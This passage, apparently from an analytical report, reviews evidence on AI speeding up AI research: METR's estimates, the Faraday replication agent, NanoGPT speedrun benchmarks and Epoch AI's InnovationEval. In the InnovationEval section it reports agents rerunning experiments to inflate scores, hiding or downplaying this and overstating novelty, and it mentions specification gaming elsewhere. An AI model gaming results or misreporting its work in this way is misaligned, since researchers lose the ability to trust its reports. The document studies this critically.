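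Both accounts could be true. Research that AI helped with in September might not show up in a finished model until months later. AI's help could also be a major factor in keeping progress steady if each improvement takes more work than the last. And a company can release models more often without improving them any faster. But the index deserves more weight than a general interview remark in judging whether progress had sped up by October, because it tracks capability over time.

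Counting code can also overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In METR's notes, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive, which would be a large gain but much less than eightfold. When code takes less effort to write, people write programs they would not have bothered with before. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) therefore separates the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value, and shows that they can differ substantially.

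### METR's measurements of acceleration

A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at performance data, compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI.

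The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

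Even if the pace did double, AI need not have contributed any research ideas. With *s* at 0.8, engineering would only have to become about 2.7 times faster to double the pace, since 1/(0.2 + 0.8/2.7) ≈ 2. A speed-up well above 5 would be stronger evidence that AI had contributed more than engineering, because automated engineering alone could not produce it if the other fifth of the work still took as long as before.

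OpenAI's figures appear to include a speed-up of that size. They concern *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. A model's *loss* is its average prediction error, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of the loss of 13 models on the same sample of its own code (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

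The ratio is so high partly because the earlier line is nearly flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later stages of training brought most of the progress. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, gw suggests that ordinary human work alone could explain the later jump, because it had accumulated and then produced results all at once. gw recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

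AI could have helped somewhat under either explanation. But the loss record shows only that pretraining improved faster, and the timing fits gw's account well enough that forecasters should not treat the sevenfold figure as the effect of automated research. Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress because, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

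A controlled experiment avoids some of these difficulties. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from 30 November, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

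The pilot compares two AI models, so it does not show how much faster people are with AI than without it. That has become hard to measure. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20 per cent in early 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that more and more developers refused to join METR's follow-up study because they did not want to work without AI. The pilot avoids this problem by giving everyone a model.

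METR had also chosen both the task and the measure of success, so the whole exercise was research engineering. If the newer model sped up all engineering by the same factor of 1.8, and engineering were 80 per cent of the work, a whole project would go 1/(0.2 + 0.8/1.8) ≈ 1.6 times faster. A single change of model would then produce a sizeable gain without anyone choosing better research questions.

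## Faraday: an agent trained on replication as preparation for original work

The speed-up formula treats engineering as separate from choosing questions, so an agent could master engineering without choosing better questions. Falck and colleagues doubt that the two skills are so separate. In August 2026 they presented Faraday, an agent they had trained on replication tasks in the hope that it would learn broader research skills. After training, they tested it on experiments that no real paper had reported.

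They work at Inherent, a start-up that aims to find out which scientific questions are worth asking, according to The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* (2026). Replication tasks leave out that part of research, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that practice at replication prepares an agent to judge which questions are worth asking.

### What a replicator has to work out

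The argument starts from the details that papers leave out. Suppose a paper omits six settings and each has three plausible values, giving 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 combinations. If a test run takes five minutes, trying them all would take about 61 hours, and an agent with one hour can make only 12 runs. It has to look at how a run failed, guess which setting caused the failure, change it and see whether the guess was right. The agent is then forming small hypotheses and running experiments to find answers that the paper does not contain.

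Falck and colleagues add that the agent has no score showing how close a half-finished replication is to success. Developers train most agents on problems with a definite right answer, but here the agent has to judge its own progress, as a researcher does.

In their public summary, Falck and colleagues go further and say that a replicating agent must recover the work that papers leave out, such as earlier negative results. That is only partly true, because a replicator can skip the ideas that the original authors tried and dropped. The argument is therefore much stronger for diagnosing a faulty experiment than for choosing among ideas.

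### The Replica tasks

Falck and colleagues built Replica, a collection of 310 tasks drawn from 100 well-known papers. In each task, they remove one results figure from a paper, and the agent must reproduce it by running experiments. The agent gets the rest of the paper, the figure's caption, internet access, one hour, and one-seventh of a powerful graphics processor. It may not use existing code for the paper, but it may check its figure against the remaining text, which often reveals what the figure showed.

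Many of the original experiments needed far more computing power than this, so the agent has to design a smaller version. Suppose the night-picture team trained on a million photographs for a week. The agent could use fewer photographs, a smaller program or a shorter training run, but if it cuts too much, both copies of the program will do equally badly and the effect will disappear. The paper gives no guidance on what to cut. Replica is therefore more open-ended than PaperBench, where clarifications from the authors fill some of the gaps, and requires some experimental design.

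A language model, GPT-5.5, grades each attempt from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and averages the scores. It can read the agent's code, rerun it and look at the original figure. The table shows how the five dimensions apply to the night-picture paper.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | In the night-picture task |
|---|---|---|
| Visual match | The new figure resembles the missing one | It compares the two copies' accuracy at night |
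| Support for the claim | The results bear out the paper's claim, or the agent admits that they do not | The grey-trained copy does better |
| Faithful experiment | The code tests what the paper describes | The agent really trains both copies |
| Use of the budget | The agent keeps improving a weak result | It repeats a noisy comparison instead of stopping early |
| Integrity | The agent follows the rules and does not cheat | No one typed in the accuracy figures |

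### How Faraday learned

Faraday is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters. Its instructions describe it as a researcher and forbid it to write code. It plans the experiments, interprets the results, and leaves all the programming to GPT-5.5, which by one estimate is nearly 200 times as large.

Falck and colleagues trained it by trial and error on 242 of the tasks, all from machine learning papers. In each round Faraday made eight attempts at each of ten tasks. The training procedure then compared every attempt with the others at the same task:

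advantage of an attempt = its score − average score of the other seven

If one attempt scored 0.70 and the other seven averaged 0.55, its advantage was 0.15, and the procedure made the choices in that attempt more likely in future. Choices in an attempt with a negative advantage became less likely. In later rounds, the grading model also estimated how much each step had contributed, so that important decisions counted for more. Training ran for 659 rounds.

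This procedure can teach an agent to plan an experiment, divide an hour between tasks, or reject a bad result, but not to prefer one question to another, because all eight attempts in a comparison aim at the same figure.

### Faraday against larger models

Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with two much larger models working alone, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Faraday scored higher than both on 73 per cent of the training tasks. The fairer comparison uses 68 tasks held back from training, which come from papers that apply AI to fields such as materials science and weather forecasting. Faraday beat both models on 60 per cent of these, and its average score was 6 per cent higher than Claude's and 8 per cent higher than GPT-5.5's.

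A more informative comparison is with the same small model before training, which could also hand its programming to GPT-5.5 but did worse than every other agent. Since GPT-5.5 wrote the code both before and after training, most of the improvement must have come from Faraday directing the work better. Better instructions alone did not have this effect. Falck and colleagues had Claude rewrite GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times based on earlier attempts, and GPT-5.5's scores hardly changed. The final version of the instructions still included a complaint that agents were handing in work with more than 40 minutes left.

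Faraday learned from replication tasks to make better decisions about what to run and when to change approach. Such decisions are part of research taste, so this result counts against the sceptical claim that getting better at carrying out plans does not make an agent better at making them.

One pair of attempts gives an example of better direction. The missing figure came from a 2002 paper on LSTMs, an early kind of neural network with a memory. It showed networks that had learned to produce a signal switching on and off at regular intervals. In both attempts, training failed at first. GPT-5.5, working alone, chose starting values and extra training goals that pushed the network towards the desired signal, then picked a saved version that happened to show it. When Faraday's coding assistant tried to set the network's values by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a way of training that worked.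 Both attempts produced a figure, but only Faraday's was good evidence that such a network can learn the task.

Falck and colleagues chose this example from the attempts where Faraday's lead was largest, so it isn't typical. Across all the training tasks, Faraday only matched Claude on integrity and on faithfulness to the paper's method. Its advantage came from doing more experimental work, supporting the claim better and producing a figure that looked more like the original.

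### How well the grades match human judgement

Faraday had also been trained for hundreds of rounds to score well with this grader, and the other models had not. Some of its lead could therefore reflect what this grader tends to rate highly, although Faraday never saw the grading instructions. This makes human rankings an important check, and Falck and colleagues collected 117 of them from 20 people who had PhDs or were studying for them.

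In one study, people ranked six attempts at the same figure. The grader agreed with them on which of two attempts was better about 60 per cent of the time (a rank correlation of 0.19), where guessing would give 50. Two people agreed with each other about 65 per cent of the time (a correlation of 0.30). These were hard cases, because Falck and colleagues had picked tasks on which their grader and a simpler one disagreed. Even so, the result gives little support to their statement that the grader captures experts' research taste. The study also concerns taste in replications, which is narrower than taste in research questions.

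The other study was more favourable to Faraday. In 41 comparisons where the grader had put Faraday well ahead, people ranked it above both rivals 29 times, compared with about 14 expected by chance. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show people prefer Faraday's work on average.

Four scientists also commented on Faraday's replications of figures from their own papers. One praised a "nice and clever toy task design", but another comment was that "the problem selected is probably too easy". Choosing a small problem that still tests the idea is one of the parts of replication most like original work, and Faraday's choices were uneven in this small sample.

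### Twenty invented papers

The most direct evidence for a link with original research comes from a test on altered papers. Falck and colleagues drew ten papers at random, five from the training set and five from the held-back set, and had Claude write two new versions of each. One version made the same claim about different data, and the other kept the setting but changed the claim, usually to its opposite. Claude rewrote the text, caption and figure to match, so an agent could not succeed by remembering the published result.

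One of the ten papers introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. Its original figure shows that leaving out a correction step makes training unstable at some settings. The claim in the first invented version is that the same happens with pictures of clothing instead of handwritten digits, and the claim in the other is that the correction is unnecessary.

The grader preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 tasks. A grader choosing at random would favour Faraday on at least 19 about once in 50,000 tries. Falck and colleagues still claim only that Faraday innovates better "in a weak sense", and they warn that nobody has checked the grader against human judgement on invented papers.

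There are other reasons for caution. The agent still receives a complete paper with a question, a method and a claim, so it never has to propose anything. Switching from digits to clothing is mostly engineering. Faraday already outperformed GPT-5.5 on ordinary replication, and that advantage could have carried over to tasks that look almost identical. Half of the invented papers were variations on papers Faraday had trained on.

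The reversed claims raise a different problem. If the correction step in Adam really matters, an agent that runs the experiment properly will contradict the invented paper. It should then report the conflict, and the sample grading instructions for ordinary tasks give credit for this. But they also give credit for a figure that looks like the target, which an agent could produce by choosing settings where the correction makes no difference. An agent could therefore score highly either by honestly reporting the conflict or by choosing settings that seem to confirm a false claim. Falck and colleagues do not report which the agents did.

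A proper transfer test would give the agent an open question with no paper and no claimed answer, like the unpublished questions that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed on. Human experts would grade the projects without knowing which agent had done them, and would grade the choice of experiment separately from the code. The test would also compare the same model before and after replication training. Falck and colleagues made this comparison for ordinary replication, but on the invented papers they compared Faraday only with GPT-5.5.

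Even a large improvement would be hard to interpret without a control. Suppose experts accepted 10 per cent of the untrained model's projects and 30 per cent of the replication-trained model's. If a third copy, trained for just as long on ordinary programming tasks, reached 28 per cent, nearly all the gain would come from practice at long tasks in general. If the third copy stayed at 10 per cent, that would be good reason to think that replication itself teaches skills that original research needs.

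### What laser builders could not learn from papers

Without such a test, the case for shared skills depends heavily on what happens when people replicate research. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) studied laboratories trying to copy a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970, and in 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists and later visited five laboratories in North America.

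Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff with one that already had a working laser. Twice, scientists tried to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

Secrecy was part of the reason. One scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always included enough to prove success but never enough to let anyone else repeat it. The builders also did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory could not make them, and Collins estimates that working with others would have saved it perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, a British group had built a working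 laser with electrodes filed roughly into shape, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins calls this sort of knowledge *tacit*, meaning that people use it without being able to state it fully. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he compares learning science to learning a language or a culture. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a later case, in which Western scientists took until 1999 to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire from about 20 years earlier. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to the failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

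These cases strongly support the claim that papers leave out essential knowledge. They give weaker support to the claim that replicators recover it by forming and testing hypotheses, since the laser builders relied on contact with people who already had the skill. An agent working only from a paper has no such contact, so if replicating machine learning results were like building lasers, an agent that succeeded would have done something none of these physicists managed.

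But Collins himself thought the laser suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and much of the knowledge lay in physical equipment. Machine learning experiments consist of code and data. Researchers have put much of their practical knowledge into public software, and an agent can test a guess in minutes.

### One researcher's attempts at 255 papers

There is also evidence from machine learning on how people fill gaps in papers. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) covers 255 papers whose methods Raff had tried to implement between 2012 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least three-quarters of its claims, allowing for some small differences. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5 per cent. The longest successful attempt took four and a half years,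 with interruptions.

Raff had not recorded why the others failed, but he remembered ambiguous notation, missing steps and unstated settings. Sometimes he believed his program matched the description exactly, but a seemingly minor detail still made a big difference to the results. Falck and colleagues have this kind of gap in mind.

For 50 papers, Raff wrote to the authors, often to ask about such details. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors answered, and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. This closely resembles the experience of Collins's laser builders, who needed help from somebody with the knowledge. However, the two groups of papers may have differed in other ways. Authors who answer may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have made him try harder.

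Raff contacted nobody about the other 205 papers and still reproduced 139 of them, about 68 per cent. He must have filled many gaps by himself, though for some of the better-known methods he could use lecture notes and other explanations. So in machine learning, researchers can often work out missing details alone, which supports Falck and colleagues' account better than the laser study does.

But in deep learning, the branch that uses neural networks with many layers, he reproduced 27 of 28 papers. He suspects that modern software for graphics processors makes recent methods easier to rebuild. If so, deep learning papers, on which agents are mostly tested, may leave fewer hard problems to solve, which would weaken the underspecification argument. However, he reproduced none of the ten papers that needed a large computing cluster, and work at leading AI companies often needs one. All these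 figures come from one person, who chose papers that interested him and advises against generalising from the differences between topics.

### Whether replication trains researchers

Falck and colleagues' remaining argument is an analogy with human researchers who start out by replicating published results. They offer it as an observation and cite no study of it.

Raff's experience gives some support to the idea that replication prepares people for original work. He came to machine learning with little advanced mathematics and found that implementing a paper was his fastest way to get a working understanding of it. Understanding existing methods surely helps people invent new ones. But his success rate at reproducing papers did not rise measurably from year to year, though he had expected to improve with experience. He began with widely used methods, so harder papers later on could have hidden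 an improvement.

Neither Raff nor Collins measured whether replication made anyone better at original research. The success of researchers who once replicated papers is weak evidence that replication helped them, because they may have been unusually able from the start. A better study would randomly assign new doctoral students either to replicate papers or to begin their own projects, then compare the quality of their research some years later.

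Even a positive result for students might not apply to agents, because students learn more than replication while replicating papers. A supervisor tells them why one result matters and another does not, and they watch colleagues abandon projects. They can also decide that a paper was not worth the trouble. Faraday's training scores each attempt to reproduce a figure that someone else has chosen, so any ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing would have to arise as a side effect.

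Falck and colleagues named their agent after Michael Faraday, whose career they present as an example of replication leading to discovery. In 1821 a friend asked him to review the new field of electromagnetism, and he repeated the published experiments himself. While doing so he found that he could make a current-carrying wire move around a magnet, which was the beginning of the electric motor. He was already a well-known experimentalist, so replication may have given him the opportunity for the discovery more than the skill to make it. He was also free to pursue an effect outside the results he was checking, whereas an agent that did this in a Replica task and left its figure unfinished would lose marks.

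## NanoGPT records and InnovationEval: the same improvement with and without the method described

Faraday had a paper to work from in every test, even when the paper was invented, so its scores do not show how much the paper helped. Researchers can measure this by asking agents to make the same improvement with and without a description of the method. A large difference would mean that replication scores overstate what agents can do without being given the method. But if agents do badly even with the description, they must have difficulty with more than finding the idea.

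### Recreating the NanoGPT records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants take an open-source version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and train it on eight graphics processors until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. METR (2026) regards the contest as a small-scale version of real pretraining research. The contest produced Muon, a new *optimizer* (the rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training), which was later used to train much larger models such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

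Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each one, an agent receives the program behind one record and tries to match the next record. It may get no hint at all, or it may get pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), a description in ordinary prose, a short paper about the change, or a combination of these. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

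(old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

If the old record is 10 minutes and the new one is 8, an agent that reaches 9.5 minutes has recovered 0.5 of the 2 minutes, or 25 per cent of the improvement.

The table shows the average score over the 19 tasks, in per cent. The ranges cover five ways of organising the agent's search for a better program.

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
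|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | under 20 | under 20 | under 20 | under 20 |
| Prose description | 16–26 | 6–10 | 9–19 | 3–14 |
| Short paper | 12–25 | 9–20 | 15–24 | 6–34 |
| Pseudocode | 40–43 | 7–20 | 13–23 | 5–18 |
| All three | 24–46 | 24–41 | 14–26 | 10–31 |

These models date from early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. The best result was o3-mini's 46 per cent with all three hints. No agent recovered more than 20 per cent without hints, so the hints added at least 26 points to o3-mini's score. Even with the method described in three forms, o3-mini failed to recover the other 54 per cent.

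The form of the hint also mattered. Pseudocode helped o3-mini far more than the short paper did, even though the short paper is the hint most like a replication task. Pseudocode already sets out the idea as programming steps. This fits Falck and colleagues' claim that papers leave a good deal for the replicator to work out. However, the ranking of the hints differed between models, and Claude did best with the short paper in some set-ups.

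Describing the method sometimes even lowered a model's score. DeepSeek-R1 generally scored lower with a single hint than with none, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that it wrote faulty code when it attempted the more complex changes. One record depended on FlexAttention, a software component so recent that it may not have been in the models' training data. Adding an explanation of the component, with examples, lowered o3-mini's score on that record from 10 per cent to 6.

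In another experiment, o3-mini had to build on its own work. In the main test, the agent started every task from a human contestant's working program. In the chained version, it had all three hints but started each new task from the program it had produced in the previous one. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first speed-up, about 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human program, it had recovered about 60 per cent of the second.

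An original project resembles the chained version because researchers build on their own earlier results, and nobody replaces the flawed ones with correct ones. Most replication tests are too short to expose this weakness. Zhao and colleagues call the ability to reproduce results necessary but not sufficient for an autonomous research agent, and the chained experiment suggests that this ability must be quite reliable to be of much use.

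Many of the records were public before the models finished training, so an agent in the condition with no hints might have remembered a method that the test was supposed to withhold. This can't have helped much in 2025, when scores were below 20 per cent, but it becomes a serious problem with more capable models.

### Prime Intellect's runs without the human method

Agents are now doing much better in the contest itself. By April 2026, METR had counted four recent contributions credited to AI agents. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that agents had made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in a version of the contest where contestants are mainly limited to changing the optimizer and its settings. That version is scored by the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 needed 2,930 steps,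 beating the human figure of 2,990.

The agents had few new ideas, and Prime Intellect, an AI company, thought they might have focused too much on changes that other people had already submitted. It cut off internet access for its next experiment, which it reported in August in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The company made 153 runs with 18 models, and some runs lasted more than a week. Each agent had eight powerful graphics processors and a program that needed 3,290 steps. By then a human contestant had submitted a record of 2,600 steps. The agents knew that a better method existed but not what it was.

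Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps. It therefore closed

(3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) = 564/690 ≈ 82 per cent

of the gap between the starting program and the human record. The table gives the same calculation for a selection of models, after one day and at the end of each model's best run.

| Model | Gap closed after one day | Gap closed by the end | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
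| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Half of Fable 5's progress came after the first day, whereas o1 hardly improved after its first hour on PaperBench in 2025.

The exact ranking is less certain. After a day, Fable 5 and Opus 5 were only 35 steps apart, while two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54. Prime Intellect also usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising. It found that Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led whether it limited every model to the same time, number of experiments or amount of text written.

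The 82 per cent figure also depends on what counts as the human achievement. In a related test, NanoGPT-Bench, the company Intology gave agents about 2.7 days and no internet access, and the agents recovered less than 10 per cent of five months of human progress.

### Whether the agents found anything new

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. All the changes that worked resembled ones in the existing literature, such as limiting how far a single update can move the weights of the model being trained, or averaging several versions of that model near the end of training. Almost every model doing the research found the same changes. Prime Intellect was surprised by this and could not tell whether the contest discourages new ideas or the models have few of them.

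Human contestants also reuse existing ideas, as one did with FlexAttention, so a record can be useful without being original. But the human contest also produced Muon. This evidence suggests that agents can make substantial progress towards a result they have not seen, even if they don't contribute an idea that researchers elsewhere would want to adopt, as Muon was.

Results from another speedrun suggest that this may be changing. Its contestants train a program to recognise small pictures from a collection called CIFAR. According to the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable introduced innovations of its own, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made shallow changes to an existing record, such as shortening the training schedule. One contest isn't enough to show that Fable has new ideas and older models don't, but it is a reason not to treat the lack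 of novelty in Prime Intellect's runs as a fixed limit.

### Telling a good idea from a lucky run

The models had similar ideas, so their scores differed mostly because of how they ran experiments and read the results. This was difficult because the same program gives a slightly different loss depending on the *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the model's starting values.

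Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average loss over eight fixed seeds was below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, a margin that luck alone would beat about one time in a thousand. If the variation follows a bell curve, the margin of 0.00141 equals about 3.1 standard errors of an eight-run average. The standard deviation of a single run is then

(0.00141/3.1) × √8 ≈ 0.0013

Suppose a change really lowers the loss by 0.001. If an agent runs the old and new programs once each, the better program will look worse about 29 per cent of the time. With three runs of each, this falls to about 17 per cent, and with eight to about 6 per cent. But eight runs of every idea would use up the budget quickly, so the agent has to decide which ideas to test that many times.

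Weaker models gave up whole families of ideas after a single run, and sometimes treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful change because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments on three seeds and used eight only when the result looked promising. They also went back to ideas that had failed earlier, because a change that does nothing in one program may help after other parts of the program have changed. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that made results worse separately but improved them together.

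Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise, and in 62 of about 100 runs they measured it themselves. In 42 runs they discovered, without any hint, that running the same program twice on the same seed gives slightly different results. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect finer differences by comparing two programs on one seed.

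The agents in these runs had no way of knowing whether a failed idea deserved another try, a problem that a replicator largely avoids. The best models showed some research taste, in that they knew when to persist and when to stop. But Prime Intellect had chosen the question, and the agents could see from a score exactly how well they were doing, so their success is little evidence of whether they could choose a good question.

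### The method that InnovationEval asked agents to find

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a harder test, InnovationEval, which measures whether agents can make a discovery comparable to one in a recent paper they have never seen. The agent must beat a strong existing method with a new technique for *post-training*, the stage after a language model has learned to predict text (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It has to come up with ideas, program them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

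For comparison, Epoch AI used *self-distillation policy optimization* (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. SDPO was meant to improve on GRPO, an existing method that works much like Faraday's training and favours attempts that a checker scores above their group's average. GRPO gives every word in an attempt the same credit or blame, even if only one was wrong. If all the attempts fail, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing.

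Often the checker could provide more than a score, for example an error message that names the faulty line. SDPO uses this extra information by having the model mark its own work. After an attempt, the model sees the feedback and goes through its original answer again, word by word. At each word, the procedure compares how likely the model was to write it before and after seeing the feedback:

credit for a word = log(probability with feedback ÷ probability without feedback)

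In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, a model has to write a program that lists the numbers from 1 to *n*. Its program includes *n* itself, and the feedback is that it shouldn't. Suppose the model gave the piece of code that adds 1 to the upper limit a probability of 90 per cent before reading the feedback and 10 per cent afterwards. The credit is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so training makes the model less likely to write that piece again. If another piece of the program has a probability of 95 per cent both times, its credit is log(1) = 0, and training doesn't push its probability up or down. The model can in effect correct itself this way, without a more capable model to teach it.

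On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO raised a small model's accuracy to 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 for GRPO. It also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. On science and tool-use questions, where the only feedback was a score, Hübotter and colleagues used the model's successful attempts as feedback on its failures. SDPO scored 70.2 per cent on these questions, compared with 66.6 for GRPO.

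Most of the ideas behind SDPO already existed. Researchers knew that models could often correct a mistake after seeing feedback, and they had long trained models to imitate stronger ones. The new idea was to train the model without feedback to imitate the model with it. SDPO is therefore a reasonable target for agents that are good at recombining known techniques.

### Results without the paper

Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. In Hübotter and colleagues' work on science questions, each run took about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. If Epoch AI's GPUs were similar, each agent could have made about 125 runs of that size.

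Neither agent found anything comparable to SDPO. Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. On a generous assessment, its technique achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over the existing method. Owen and Bye lowered this to 15 per cent, mainly because Sol's technique made training much slower.

To illustrate the adjustment, suppose the existing method scores 40 after ten hours of training and SDPO scores 50. A new technique scores 43.5 after the same number of training steps, which is 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it takes 15 hours to complete them. After ten hours it scores only 41.5, which is 15 per cent of the gain. Comparing the methods at equal times is fairer, because the others could also have used five more hours. In Sol's case, the 15 per cent also leaves out improvements outside the scope of the task.

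Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance.

Both agents nevertheless reported success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. According to the transcripts, both agents recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them.

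Picking the best of many runs in this way can produce a large apparent gain. Suppose a useless technique scores the same as the existing method on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. If the human gain were 7.6 points, the size of SDPO's lead on LiveCodeBench, the useless technique would appear to achieve 20 per cent of it, more than Sol's adjusted score.

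In their write-ups, the agents also exaggerated how new their techniques were. They described at length mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods that, according to their reasoning, they had built on. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. In any case, a person would have to check every result, which makes it less useful to hand the research to agents.

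In the speedrun, Fable 5 closed 82 per cent of the gap and Sol closed 36 per cent. In InnovationEval, Sol came out ahead because it made a small improvement and Fable 5 made none. Many small gains can add up in the speedrun, whereas the task in InnovationEval is to find one substantial method. Prime Intellect also used a fixed checking program to keep agents from getting credit for random variation, which agents in its earlier experiments had exploited. A model that is very good at finding improvements under a strict check may still mislead people when it reports its own results.

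Fable 5's low score may have another cause. R&D World reports that the model is deliberately limited on frontier AI research tasks. The limits evidently did not stop it from leading the speedrun, but they may have affected the two tests differently. Its failure in InnovationEval is therefore weaker evidence than Sol's about what the underlying model could do.

### Agents that already knew the method

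Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised its details. Epoch AI ran them on the same task and reran Fable 5 with the text of the paper, which gave three conditions.

| What the agent knew | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not the method | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% of SDPO's gain (35% before adjustment) |
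| Not the method | Fable 5 | No improvement |
| The method, probably from memory | GPT-6 Astra | The highest score, but short of SDPO |
| The method, probably from memory | Fable 5.1 | Tried SDPO, gave it up and fell short |
| The method, from the supplied paper | Fable 5 | Less than 100% of SDPO's gain |

Astra got its score by partly rebuilding SDPO. SDPO doesn't appear in its write-up, but Astra had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye conclude that most of the score came from memory. A reader who had seen only the score and write-up could have mistaken a partial replication for a discovery. Any test of originality has this problem once its answer is public, and testers can rule it out only by using results newer than the model's training data.

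Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. Someone certain that the method worked would have kept looking for the mistake. Fable 5.1 seems to have remembered the method but not trusted it enough to continue.

### Why the paper was not enough

Fable 5 had the SDPO paper's central idea, formulas and explanation of why the method works, but it still did not match SDPO. This counts against the view, held by some people who doubt the value of replication scores, that execution is the easy part because a replicating agent only carries out someone else's plan.

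A comparison of the two conditions separates the sources of failure. Let *N* be the share of the human gain that an agent achieves without the method, and *P* the share it achieves with the paper. Then

1 − *N* = (*P* − *N*) + (1 − *P*)

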